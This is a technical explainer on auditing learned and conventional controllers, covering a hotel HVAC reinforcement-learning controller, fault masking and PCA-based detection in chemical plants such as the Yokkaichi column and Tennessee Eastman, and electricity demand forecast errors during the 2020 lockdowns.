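The forecaster never stops learning. Every five minutes it makes a prediction, compares the previous one with the new reading, and adjusts its weights by one small step. A corrupt reading would therefore also be a corrupt training example, and five gates limit the damage:

1. The missing-reading gate fills a gap in the inputs from the unit's own pattern at that time of day over the past three days. If the reading that the forecaster was trying to predict is missing, the program uses the last forecast and never a zero.
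2. The range gate cuts temperatures off at physical limits for that type of unit, and other readings at a band around their usual values.
3. The tensor gate replaces infinite or undefined numbers with zero before they reach the network.
4. The learning gate skips an update if the error or the resulting correction is not a finite number, and caps the size of the correction.
5. The lifecycle gate can reject a whole cycle, prevents half-written saves, and refuses to start if the saved weights do not fit the network. Without that refusal, the program could restart from random weights and produce noise while appearing healthy.

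A corrupt reading within the permitted range can still get through, but it moves each weight by at most one small step, whether the error is 2 °C or 10 °C. The hotel's records contained three spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 °C, each lasting one cycle. The forecasts settled again within one, five and nine cycles, or 45 minutes at most.

The limit applies to each cycle separately, so it protects against brief faults but not slow ones. A thermometer that drifts by 0.1 °C a month passes all five gates 288 times a day, and the forecaster learns the drift. Ali and colleagues report an average error of 0.37 °C for the large air-handling units over three months, and nearly the same over eighteen months without retraining. This is good evidence that the forecasts continue to match the thermometer readings, but those readings could all be wrong.

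### A simulator built from logs

The first version of the controller learned in a simulator that the developers built from the hotels' records. The simulator predicted what would follow a given valve position by finding the seven most similar moments in a unit's log and using the changes that came next. This was a problem because the conventional controls had opened the valves in response to hot rooms.

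Suppose the program must predict what happens in a room at 22 °C with the valve 80% open. The log has no such case, only cool rooms with nearly closed valves and hot rooms with open ones. If the lookup returns the cool rooms, the valve seems to have no effect, and if it returns the hot rooms, opening the valve seems to go with heat. Statisticians write the relationship in the log as *p*(temperature | valve). A controller needs *p*(temperature | do(valve)), which describes the temperature when someone sets the valve regardless of how hot the room is.

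Both errors occurred. On most units the simulated valve had no effect, and on some the simulator reproduced the link between hot rooms and open valves. A separate check found that valve position and energy use moved in opposite directions in the simulator on 26 of 45 units, although they rose and fell together in the real records, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.97. The developers made energy use rise with valve position in the simulator, which cut the error in energy over six hours to about a sixth of its earlier value.

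During training, the controller also moved away from the recorded data, into conditions where the simulator had no records to look up. In one run the value model, which estimates an action's total future reward, reached −34,000. The system discounts future rewards by 2% per step, so even a penalty of 1 at every step forever would total only −50. Every remedy that worked brought the controller back towards the recorded data, where the developers could use the records directly, so they retired the simulator. The second version learns each night from the building's own log, with a penalty for deviating from the actions of the version already in use.

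Ordinary software tests would probably have missed all this. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) describes a simulated building that passed every automated check of its code, although its carbon dioxide level sometimes exceeded 8,000 parts per million and its fine-particle count could fall below zero. The checks showed that the program did what its developers had specified, but could not show that a real building would behave that way.

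### What the shadow run can reveal

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places shadow running after simulation and replay and before a small live trial. In the hotel's shadow run, the controller's requests rise with room temperature, as they should (r = 0.55). On the small fan-coil units, however, the requests jump between extremes, and this version of the controller had never trained on units of that kind. The fans of these units were also off in 23% of cycles, while the training records showed them as always on. Comparing live readings with the training records was enough to find this clear OOD input, without a special detector. The run has produced no energy result because the hotel's energy meter is awaiting repair.

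The main limit of shadow running is that the log records only outcomes produced by the conventional controls. If the learned controller requests 60% and the conventional loop sets 35%, the next temperature results from the 35% setting, so feedback-induced shift stays hidden.

The rule on valve speed adds a less obvious problem. It limits each move to 10 points from the last position sent to the valve, which in shadow running always comes from the conventional controller. After the rule is applied, each request therefore stays within 10 points of the conventional position, but in live control such moves would add up. An auditor should ask for the requests as they were before the rule changed them.

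Shadow data also need care in training. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) recommends discarding records in which the chosen and executed actions differ, but in a shadow run that could be nearly all of them. The hotel system instead stores the executed action, so it learns correctly what the valve did, but almost entirely from the conventional controller's choices. Shadow running, however long, also cannot measure the energy a learned controller would save. In the 2025 study, the learned controller ran the heating and cooling of a house for a month, and the measured energy savings were about 21%.

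### A baseline for energy use

Once a learned controller runs the hotel, nobody can observe what the conventional controls would have used on the same day. The baseline estimates it in four steps:

1. Collect the daily energy use and the weather on days when the conventional controls ran the building.
2. Fit a formula that predicts energy use from the weather.
3. On each later day, put that day's weather into the formula to get *Ê*, the predicted use.
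4. Subtract the metered use *E*. The saving is *S = Ê − E*, and a negative saving is waste.

Gondian and Thiery (2026), in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*, give the usual form of the formula. For a building that only needs cooling, it reduces to

*Ê = b + α* max(0, *θ − θ<sub>c</sub>*),

where *θ* is the day's average outdoor temperature, *θ<sub>c</sub>* is the temperature above which the building needs cooling, *b* is the constant load and *α* is the extra energy per degree. The hotel's version adds humidity and other inputs, nine in all, and a search set *θ<sub>c</sub>* at 20.25 °C. The developers tried 295 candidates, including several kinds of machine learning, and this simple regression tied for first place.

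As an invented example, let *b* be 4,000 kWh and *α* 300 kWh per degree. On a day that averages 30.25 °C, the formula predicts 7,000 kWh. If the meter shows 7,700, the hotel used 10% more than expected. Every room may still have stayed in its comfort range, perhaps because the controller held them all at the cool end. In that case, the excess would show up against the baseline but not in the comfort records or the error log.

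The second hotel has a heat meter on its main chilled-water supply, which measures how much cooling the building takes. This meter can detect valves that open too far, but not a chiller that needs more electricity to produce the same cooling, so an auditor would want an electricity meter as well.

### How far to trust the baseline

ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, sets out measures for such baselines in its Guideline 14. The most important are CV(RMSE), the typical size of a daily error, and NMBE, the bias that remains when positive and negative errors cancel. LBNL (2017), the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, explains both in similar terms. With *n* days, an average daily use of *Ē*, and leaving out a small correction for the number of fitted coefficients,

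CV(RMSE) = √(Σ(*E − Ê*)² / *n*) / *Ē*, and NMBE = Σ(*E − Ê*) / (*nĒ*).

A baseline that is 10% too high on one day and 10% too low on the next has a CV(RMSE) of 10% and an NMBE of zero. The hotel project set its own acceptance limits and tested the baseline on 43 days of validation data.

| Measure | Acceptance limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | at least 0.85 | 0.859 |
| CV(RMSE) | at most 15% | 14.12% |
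| NMBE | between −5% and +5% | +7.85% |
| Variance inflation factor (overlap among the inputs) | below 10 | 2.71 |

The accuracy figure appears to be 1 minus the CV(RMSE). If so, the first two rows are the same test. The baseline failed the bias limit, but the developers put it into service anyway. They attribute the failure to a change at the hotel, which used 26% more energy in December 2025 than a year earlier for the same peak heat and humidity.

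Ali and colleagues report a much better result in their abstract. Over 46 later days under conventional control, none of which were in the baseline's training data, the predicted total was within 0.07% of the metered total. They label these days "post-AI", which suggests that another AI system had run the hotel before. The close match is partly luck. Daily errors in the held-out periods had a CV(RMSE) of at least 8.6%, and if the errors are independent, the average over 46 days would typically be off by 8.6/√46, or about 1.3%, even with no bias. On another held-out period the total was off by 6.05%, and retraining on a longer history reduced the error to 1.38%.

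Daily errors are usually not independent either, since a busy week at a hotel can raise energy use for several days in a row. Gondian and Thiery discuss an earlier test on 537 commercial buildings, in which the best method's 95% intervals contained the true yearly use only 71% of the time. Some of those buildings may have changed during the test, which would make the methods look worse than they are. Gondian and Thiery therefore used thousands of simulated French homes, where they knew nothing had changed. A Bayesian method that allows for correlated errors gave reliable intervals on these homes. The hotel project resamples its data in blocks of seven days, which keeps neighbouring days together.

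With the hotel's daily errors, Guideline 14's formula gives about four weeks to measure a 10% saving to within half its size at 68% confidence. A 5% saving takes about four months, because halving the effect quadruples the time needed. Telling the change from zero at 95% confidence takes roughly as long, and the delays are the same for waste of the same size.

### When the baseline itself drifts

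The baseline represents the hotel as it was when the formula was fitted. If the hotel then opens a restaurant, it would use more energy under the conventional controls too, but the formula does not include restaurants, so the increase counts against the learned controller. If bookings fall, the energy saved by empty rooms may count as the controller's saving, and the controller could waste a good deal of energy before the calculated saving turned negative.

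Engineers call such changes non-routine events. BPA, a federal power agency in the north-western United States, describes a building that used 17% less energy than its baseline predicted during daytime hours over two weeks in May. The gap shows that something changed, but someone still has to find the cause. *Detecting the undetected* treats telling such events from ordinary noise as an open problem. LBNL (2019) asks for each savings claim to list the non-routine events and state how well the baseline period covered the range of later conditions. The second item amounts to an OOD check on the baseline, because the baseline has to extrapolate in a summer hotter than any it was fitted on.

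The hotel system refits its baseline every quarter, using only days under conventional control. Once the learned controller runs the building every day, there are no such days to add. The planned live pilot would keep providing them by alternating the two controllers day by day, as the BCOOLER trials did. But refitting has the same drawback as BCOOLER's daily retraining: the baseline gradually absorbs any decline in the equipment's performance. If an auditor keeps the old baseline, a widening gap between it and the new one points to a change in the building that affects both controllers.

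### The sixty-day replay and the levels of evidence

To test the second version of the controller, the developers ran sixty days of hotel records through the same kind of small computer in two and a half days. They began with the method as first specified, but the value model stuck at the limit of its permitted range, and the valve positions moved 49 to 90 percentage points away from those of the controller in use. All of these positions were between 0 and 100%, so a range check alone would have passed them. The developers used these results to set the penalties and corrections in the current version.

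Ali and colleagues conclude that the replay establishes the controller's fitness to take control, but that only a live pilot can show that it does better than the old one. They are clearly right about the pilot, since the temperatures in a replay result from the old valve positions, whatever the new controller requests. Their claim about fitness has less support. The figures they publish from the replay mostly describe the method that failed, and they give no interim scores for the current method. They did fix the current method's criteria in advance, including a median distance of at most 5 points from the previous version. However, a controller that copied the previous version, including any waste, would meet that criterion perfectly.

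They arrange the possible evidence in five levels:

| Evidence | What it can support | Position at the hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison in the simulator | A claim about the simulator | Done, for a simulator they have since retired |
| Scores on held-out records | How the controller's choices relate to recorded ones | Criteria fixed, interim values unpublished |
| Shadow run | Whether the live advice is sensible | Under way on 104 units |
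| Live pilot | Comfort and energy in the building | Not started |
| Comparison with the energy baseline | A certified saving | Needs the pilot and a working meter |

The order is useful to an auditor because it stops a developer from offering evidence of one kind for a claim of another.

### Auditing a learned value model

Many learned controllers contain a value model like the one that reached −34,000. Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, tested one that seemed almost perfect, from a controller that set the dampers, fan and cooling valve of a simulated four-zone office. They wanted to use the value model to score actions proposed by a language model because it took less than a tenth of a millisecond per action, while a full simulation took nearly a second.

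They stopped the simulation at 30 moments and had the language model propose 16 actions at each. Removing invalid and duplicate actions left 470. For each action, they restarted the simulation from the same moment, applied the action for five minutes and let the trained controller run the rest of the day. The reward collected is the action's true return under that reward and that controller. Across all 470 actions, the value model's estimates correlated with the true returns at r = 0.9995, but its top-rated action was the best one at only 7 of the 30 moments, compared with about 2 for random choice. It ranked pairs of actions from the same moment correctly 69% of the time.

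These results are compatible because most of the variation in return has nothing to do with the action. A moment early in the morning has a whole day of reward ahead of it, and one late in the afternoon has very little. Invented numbers show the effect:

| Time | Action | True return | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:20 | A | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| 08:20 | B | 80.3 | 79.9 |
| 17:20 | A | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 17:20 | B | 5.3 | 5.1 |

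The correlation here is above 0.999, but the estimates favour the wrong action both times. A controller chooses only among actions at the same moment, so an auditor needs the ranking within each moment. Shioda and colleagues recommend checking this ranking before training begins, using actions from the model that will be trained. A pilot with 10 moments was enough for them to reject the value model.

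Unfamiliar actions may be part of the cause. About 77% of the proposed actions, paired with the conditions at the time, were further from the controller's own behaviour than 95% of a reference sample. The study did not test whether those were the actions that were ranked badly. Its simulator does not represent any particular building, and its 30 moments come from only three days.

An energy baseline, like an exact return, depends on what it counts. In the same simulated office, OpenAI's GPT-5 ran the equipment for five summer days and used about 7% less electricity than a good rule-based controller. It also took in 8% less outdoor air and kept carbon dioxide within the limit less often. An energy baseline would have recorded the saving but not these other changes. The five-day totals are also misleading. The rule-based controller's cumulative excess of carbon dioxide was more than twice GPT-5's,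 but most of it came from one bad day, and GPT-5 was slightly worse over the other four.

The hotel's value model has not had this kind of audit. Its developers compare its estimates with the returns that followed the conventional controller's actions, and they discard its value scores if the average error exceeds 5. This comparison covers only one action at each moment, so it doesn't test whether the model ranks alternative actions correctly. The developers also count how often the learned controller's larger departures from the conventional valve position go in the physically right direction. That count is more relevant to ranking, but it does not measure how much better the result would have been. A full audit would be difficult because nobody can return a real hotel to 08:20 to try another valve position, and the simulator that might have been used instead got the valve's effect wrong.

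## Hidden faults in chemical plants under feedback control

In 2022 a learned controller ran part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days without a break, and a later version still runs it. A feedback controller can keep the liquid level steady and the product good even when something in the plant has gone wrong, because it moves a valve until the target variable looks right again. The fault then shows up in the valve position or the flow, which may be well within its own limits.

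### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR at the time and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The column separates substances with similar boiling points, according to Yokogawa (2022), the control-systems company that built the controller. The column should use as much waste heat as possible, to save steam, while keeping the liquid at a suitable level. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature, and conventional control loops did not handle these changes. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article.

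The learned controller ran both valves for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and the companies report no manual takeover and no product outside specification. In interviews for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say the model works within 5% of the target level. During the trial, operators phoned one of them several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

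The plant kept its existing protections, including its main control system, emergency shutdown, fire protection, and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The engineers also put rule-based limits on the controller, and operators could switch it off. The fallback for this column is manual control, which depends on people who no longer adjust these valves every day.

The developers trained the controller on a simulator, then checked its behaviour on past and live data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with it. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. This stage can reveal more than shadow running because the accepted settings reach the plant and their effects appear in the data. But the operators could reject the strangest recommendations, so the plant still did not enter all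 the conditions the controller would have created on its own.

The controller resumed operation after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it a year later. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable operation through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C, and 40% less steam use than under manual control. The steam figure comes from a comparison with earlier use, not from alternating days as in the BCOOLER trials, so other changes at the plant may account for part of the reduction. An ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global says that by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

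In its 2023 statement, Yokogawa cites the model's robustness, saying the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. In a later account, Yokogawa says a new version of the model started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the trial. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, or mean different things by "the same model". Only a version history could settle this. The discrepancy matters to an auditor because a model that engineers had adjusted to the modified plant would be much weaker evidence of robustness.

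None of these statements explains how anyone would notice that the column or its sensors had slowly drifted from what the simulator represented. They give no alarm thresholds, false alarm rates or comparisons between predicted and measured behaviour. A diagram of the model's life cycle in PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) includes a "performance report generator", so some reporting does exist.

The technology has since spread. Yokogawa (2025) describes several coordinated controllers that run the unit removing acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Aramco introduced them in three phases. In initial results, the unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, but detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of the company's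 main plant control system that includes AI functions as standard and goes on sale on 19 November 2026.

### How a control loop masks a fault

Suppose dirt builds up in the heat exchanger that supplies waste heat to a column like the one at Yokkaichi. Less heat gets through, and the controller adds steam to compensate. The failure is silent because the level and the purity stay on target and the steam valve is far from its limit.

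Companies rarely publish records of such faults, so researchers mostly study them on a simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Downs and Vogel published the simulation in 1993, basing it on a real process at the Eastman Chemical Company. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) still called the Tennessee Eastman data the only larger dataset available for learned fault detection in chemical processes.

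The simulated plant turns four gases into two liquid products. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which removes leftover gases from the product. The standard data contain 52 variables: 41 measurements and 11 quantities that the control system adjusts, such as valve positions. *SensorSCAN* (2022) describes the 20 usual faults. Faults 1 to 7 are sudden steps, 8 to 12 are increases in variability, 13 is a slow drift in the reaction, 14 and 15 are sticking valves, and the remaining five have no published cause.

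Sun, Paiva and colleagues (2019) describe a standard test run in *Fault Detection and Identification Using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*. The plant runs normally for 160 samples, taken every three minutes, and then with the fault for another 800. If the control system can compensate for the fault, the plant behaves normally again. Otherwise, it leaves its normal operating region.

Fault 5 is a step change in the temperature of the cooling water entering the condenser, which cools the vapour from the reactor before it reaches the separator. This simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how a loop can compensate. Water enters at 20 °C, leaves at 35 °C and flows at 10 kg per second, so it removes 10 × 4.19 × 15, or about 630 kW. The incoming water then warms to 25 °C.

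1. The water now removes only about 420 kW at the same flow if it still leaves at 35 °C.
2. The vapour leaves the condenser warmer, and the temperature in the separator starts to rise.
3. The temperature loop opens the cooling-water valve further.
4. At 15 kg per second the water again removes 630 kW, and the separator returns to its setpoint.

The fault is still there, but it no longer shows in the separator temperature. It shows in the cooling water flow, which is 50% higher than before. A temperature limit would catch this fault only if the separator overheated before the loop compensated, and a flow limit would probably miss it too, because the plant needs that much water on some normal days. The loop also has less spare cooling capacity, so if the cooling water warms again, the valve may open fully and the temperature will then rise.

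The simulated plant shows the same effect in fault 4, a similar step change in the reactor's cooling water. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, calculated that the adjusted flow of reactor cooling water contributed far more to the alarm than any other variable.

### T² and squared prediction error

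An engineer can look for a displaced valve by checking whether the variables still relate to each other as they do in normal operation. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of readings varies together. The engineer takes a record of normal operation and rescales each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The rescaled readings at each moment form a vector *z*. The directions are the perpendicular unit eigenvectors *p<sub>i</sub>* of the covariance matrix of these vectors, and each eigenvalue *λ<sub>i</sub>* is the variance of the data along *p<sub>i</sub>*. The score *t<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*z* measures how far *z* lies along *p<sub>i</sub>*.

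The engineer keeps the *a* directions with the largest variance, which describe the plant's normal pattern, and treats the others as noise. T² measures how far a reading lies from the average within the pattern:

*T²* = Σ<sub>*i ≤ a*</sub> *t<sub>i</sub>*² / *λ<sub>i</sub>*

Dividing by *λ<sub>i</sub>* means that a large move counts for little in a direction in which the plant often moves. The squared prediction error (SPE), which many papers call Q, measures how far the reading lies from the pattern itself. The kept scores give a reconstruction *ẑ* = Σ<sub>*i ≤ a*</sub> *t<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub>*, and the error is the squared length of what is left over:

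*SPE* = ‖*z − ẑ*‖² = Σ<sub>*i > a*</sub> *t<sub>i</sub>*²

The last step works because the eigenvectors are perpendicular. If the engineer keeps every eigenvector, the residual is zero and T² becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is also used as an OOD score for images.

In a hypothetical plant, a valve is on average 50% open, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the flow through it averages 100 m³ per hour, with a standard deviation of 10. Alarm limits set three standard deviations from the mean allow 35 to 65% for the valve and 70 to 130 m³ per hour for the flow. Valve opening and flow normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95.

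The covariance matrix of the rescaled variables has 1 on the diagonal and 0.95 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.95, in the direction where valve and flow rise together, and 0.05, in the direction where one rises and the other falls. The engineer keeps the first direction, so with rescaled readings *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>,

*T²* = (*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)² / (2 × 1.95), and *SPE* = (*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)² / 2.

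If the readings are normally distributed, 99% of them have a T² below 6.63 and an SPE below 0.05 × 6.63, or 0.33.

| Situation | Valve | Flow | T² (limit 6.63) | SPE (limit 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary busy hour | 55% | 110 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Exceptionally high demand | 64% | 128 | 8.04 | 0 |
| Partly blocked valve | 60% | 100 | 1.03 | 2.00 |

All six readings are within their own limits. In the last row, a flow loop has opened the partly blocked valve until the flow returned to 100. T² is the same as in the ordinary busy hour, but the SPE is six times its limit because that flow does not normally require a valve 60% open. In the middle row, T² raises an alarm even though the valve opening and the flow are exactly in their normal relationship.

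Detection may still take a long time. With the flow held at 100, the SPE exceeds its limit of 0.33 only when the valve is about 4 points further open than usual. If the blockage makes the controller open the valve one point further each month, a typical reading crosses the limit after about four months. Averaging many readings would reduce the noise and shorten the delay, as long as the average still reflects current conditions.

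### Detection rates for easy and hard faults

Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared five detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process. They trained each one only on fault-free data and set its threshold at three standard deviations above the average error. The table gives the percentage accuracy they report for some of the faults.

| Fault | Limits on each sensor | PCA at several time scales | Autoencoder | Regression ensemble | LSTM |
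|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, reactor cooling water temperature | 87.1 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| 6, loss of feed A | 87.1 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 99.7 | 98.6 |
| 14, sticking reactor cooling valve | 87.1 | 79.1 | 85.9 | 99.7 | 98.6 |
| 13, slow drift in the reaction | 82.5 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| 5, condenser cooling water temperature | 41.0 | 16.4 | 65.7 | 99.7 | 28.6 |
| 10, temperature of feed C | 49.3 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 66.1 | 20.7 |
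| 19, unknown cause | 42.3 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 69.4 | 22.8 |

The autoencoder is a neural network that compresses and reconstructs the readings, and the LSTM is one that predicts sequences. The regression ensemble predicts each variable from all the others with simple linear formulas. Like SPE, it tests whether the variables keep their usual relationships, but it scores far above the PCA detector on fault 5, possibly because SPE adds up the errors of dozens of variables, so the noise in the others can hide a steady error in one flow. The LSTM may do poorly on fault 5 because it predicts from recent readings. Once the loop has settled, those readings include the displaced flow, and the network may predict that the displacement will continue.

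Accuracy is a poor measure here because it counts correctly classified normal samples as well as detected faults. In the standard test run, 160 of the 960 samples are normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 16.7%. If the benchmark used that run, the PCA detector's 16.4% for fault 5 is no better than never raising an alarm.

The 8.9% for fault 19 is even stranger. It corresponds to 85 correct samples, so at least 75 of the 160 normal samples (47%) would have set off false alarms, although the threshold was meant to allow about 0.3%. Either the detector failed badly on normal data, or the benchmark arranged its samples differently from the standard run. Ammar Khodja and colleagues give no false alarm rates that would show which. Their summary also reports 80 to 100% for the regression ensemble, but their results show between 65 and 70% for five of the 17 faults.

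*Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) avoids this confusion by using two separate measures. The fault detection rate is the share of faulty samples the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal samples it flags. In an earlier comparison, *Explainability* (2021), PCA had an average detection rate of 61.8% with T² and 74.7% with SPE. SPE should do better if the feedback loops mostly leave some variables displaced relative to the others.

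The benchmark does not report detection delays, but its accuracy figures put a rough upper bound on them. If the regression ensemble classified 99.7% of 960 samples correctly, it made three mistakes, so it detected faults 4, 5, 6 and 14 within about ten minutes. It made 64 mistakes on fault 13, a slow drift, so the delay there could have been up to just over three hours. These bounds hold only for the standard run, and even the longer run is short compared with the months that fouling takes in a real plant.

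### Faults 3, 9 and 15

Ammar Khodja and colleagues omit faults 3, 9 and 15 from their published table without comment. Fault 3 is a step change in the temperature of feed D, fault 9 is random variation in the same temperature, and fault 15 is a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water. Omitting these faults is common. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) gives the usual reason, that they cause no observable change in the mean, variance or higher moments of the data, so no detector has enough information to find them. *Explainability* and *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) also describe the three as unobservable or difficult to diagnose.

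Leaving out three of the 20 faults is reasonable for a comparison of algorithms, since a fault that nobody can detect does not help to rank them. For an auditor, however, it removes the most relevant cases, because a fault that the control system absorbs without a measurable trace is very close to a silent failure. The omission also raises the averages. The regression ensemble averages 88.5% over the 17 published faults. If it never raised an alarm on the other three, its average over all 20 would be below 78%.

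A thermometer on the pipe for feed D would reveal fault 3 directly. Faults 14 and 15 are both sticking cooling valves, but several detectors find fault 14 almost every time, which suggests that the type of defect matters less than its effect on the measured variables.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues also report a result that appears to contradict the claim that the data contain no information about these faults. They trained a network on labelled examples of all 20 faults, and it identified the fault with 98.76% accuracy. If each fault made up a twentieth of the test data, the network must have identified faults 3, 9 and 15 correctly at least 92% of the time, even if all its errors were on those three. It may have found patterns that the simpler statistics miss. It may also have learned to recognise particular simulation runs, if pieces of the same run were in both the training and the test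 data. The network also uses later readings to classify earlier ones, so in live use its diagnosis would be delayed until those readings arrived. Operators could not train it for a plant that had no labelled records of its own faults.

### Disputes over the scores

Detection scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) notes that test protocols vary widely and that dataset flaws can inflate results. It describes a comparison of thirty detectors on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process and two real pilot plants. Average scores on the real plants were far below those that researchers usually publish for the simulator, and no method was consistently the best. The comparison used summary scores and did not fix a false alarm rate in advance, so it does not show an operator how many faults a detector would find at an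 acceptable number of alarms.

Researchers also disagree about how well PCA works. The same paper cites work in which PCA, with careful data preparation, detected a high share of attacks on industrial control systems. But PCA missed every fault in *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025), which monitored ten copies of the Tennessee Eastman plant together and put each fault into only one of them. Methods that allow for nonlinear relations among the variables found some of the faults. The paper attributes the difference to the feedback loops, which probably make these relations nonlinear. A single faulty plant among ten also gives a weak signal, but the signal was equally weak for the methods that found faults.

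Changes in production can also make faults harder to detect. The simulated plant can run in different modes, each with its own proportions of the two products and its own typical flows, pressures and temperatures. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained in one mode may not work in another. Training on all the modes together prevents false alarms when the product changes, but the detector may then accept a reading that is normal for one product and wrong for the current one. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) tries to solve this problem by taking the current product into account.

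### From conventional loops to learned controllers

Any controller that holds a temperature on target has to respond to a disturbance by moving something else, so a fault can be masked whether the controller uses a fixed formula or a neural network. An auditor of the Yokkaichi column should therefore look at the two valve positions and the steam used per tonne of butadiene, and compare them with values from periods of similar weather and feed. Four years of steady levels are good evidence that the controller can hold the level, but the column could have deteriorated in that time without the level changing.

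A level control loop can also hide a sensor fault almost completely. If the level sensor starts to read 5 points too high, the controller lowers the real level by 5 points and the reading returns to its target. The outflow must then equal the inflow again, so the valves return to nearly their old positions. The fault would leave little lasting trace in the flows for T² or SPE to detect, so this check again needs a second instrument.

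The normal pattern is harder to carry over, because the correlations that PCA learns depend on the controller as well as the equipment. If an engineer fits the statistics to data from manual control, and a learned controller then moves both valves at once in ways no operator would, the SPE may exceed its limit even though the plant is healthy. The engineer has to refit the statistics on data from the new controller, and again after each major update. A refit after 35 days of winter operation would not cover summer operation and, like a refit of the hotel's baseline, would treat any existing fault as normal.

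It is also unclear whether learned controllers mask faults more thoroughly than conventional ones. A conventional loop usually moves one valve, so that valve's displacement is fairly easy to find. A controller with several valves can spread its response over all of them, so each moves less. SPE might still detect the combined movement, but the Tennessee Eastman results come from conventional loops and do not test this.

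Yokogawa could run the experiment on its simulator of the column. It would simulate a fouled heat exchanger, a sticking valve or a drifting level sensor, let the learned controller compensate, and record how long T², SPE and a simple comparison of steam use take to detect each fault at the same false alarm rate. Repeating the faults under a conventional controller, on a process that such a controller can handle, would show how much of the delay comes from the learning.

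## Electricity demand forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns

In the spring of 2020, lockdowns changed electricity use within days, and forecasting models in several countries began to predict too much demand. These errors are much easier to find than a masked fault in a chemical plant, because meters record the true demand soon after each forecast.

### From forecast to power plant schedule

Supply on a power grid has to match demand at every moment, but many power plants need hours to start. Grid operators therefore decide a day ahead which plants should be ready, using a forecast of each hour's demand. During the day, they update the forecast and correct the remaining differences by raising or lowering the output of plants already running.

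The demand forecaster in this control loop only predicts demand, and the electricity market and the operators choose which plants run. PJM (2020), which runs the grid in 13 US states and the District of Columbia, described its forecasting in January 2020, just before the pandemic. Neural networks predicted demand from the weather, the calendar and measured load, other programs looked for similar days in the past, and operators then adjusted the result using their own judgement.

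If a demand forecast is too low, operators may have to bring plants online in a hurry. If it is too high, they have to compensate plants they called on but did not need, according to a manager at MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States (Tomich, 2020, *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'*). MISO and PJM had larger forecast errors in spring 2020 but saw no effect on reliability. A moderately bad forecast therefore tends to cost money without breaking any limit.

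An auditor has to look at the forecast errors themselves, because high costs don't prove that a forecast was bad. National Grid ESO, then Great Britain's grid operator, spent £161 million on balancing supply and demand in May 2020, against a benchmark of £48.4 million, but still met its demand forecasting target.

### Forecast errors on four grids

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested a generalised additive model, the type that their employer, the electricity company EDF, uses as its main forecasting tool. The model predicts demand as a sum of terms, including a smooth curve for temperature and another for the time of year. They trained it on data from January 2012 to August 2019. Its average error was 1.39% of demand from September 2019 until 15 March 2020, then 4.83% in the first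 month of lockdown and 3.12% from 16 April to 7 June. They used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in live use would probably have been somewhat larger.

Forecast error increased less in New England. *NEPOOL Participants Committee Report* (Chadalavada, 2020), by the grid operator's chief operating officer, gives average errors of 1.57% in January, 1.54% in February, 2.60% in March, 2.58% in April and 2.49% for most of May. The goal was 1.80% from January to April and 2.00% in May.

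The French figures describe a model that nobody corrected, while the New England figures describe forecasts that staff corrected by hand. According to ISO New England's *Forecasting consumer demand during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), the staff first estimated what demand would have been without the pandemic, then adjusted the estimate for what they had observed over the previous days and weeks.

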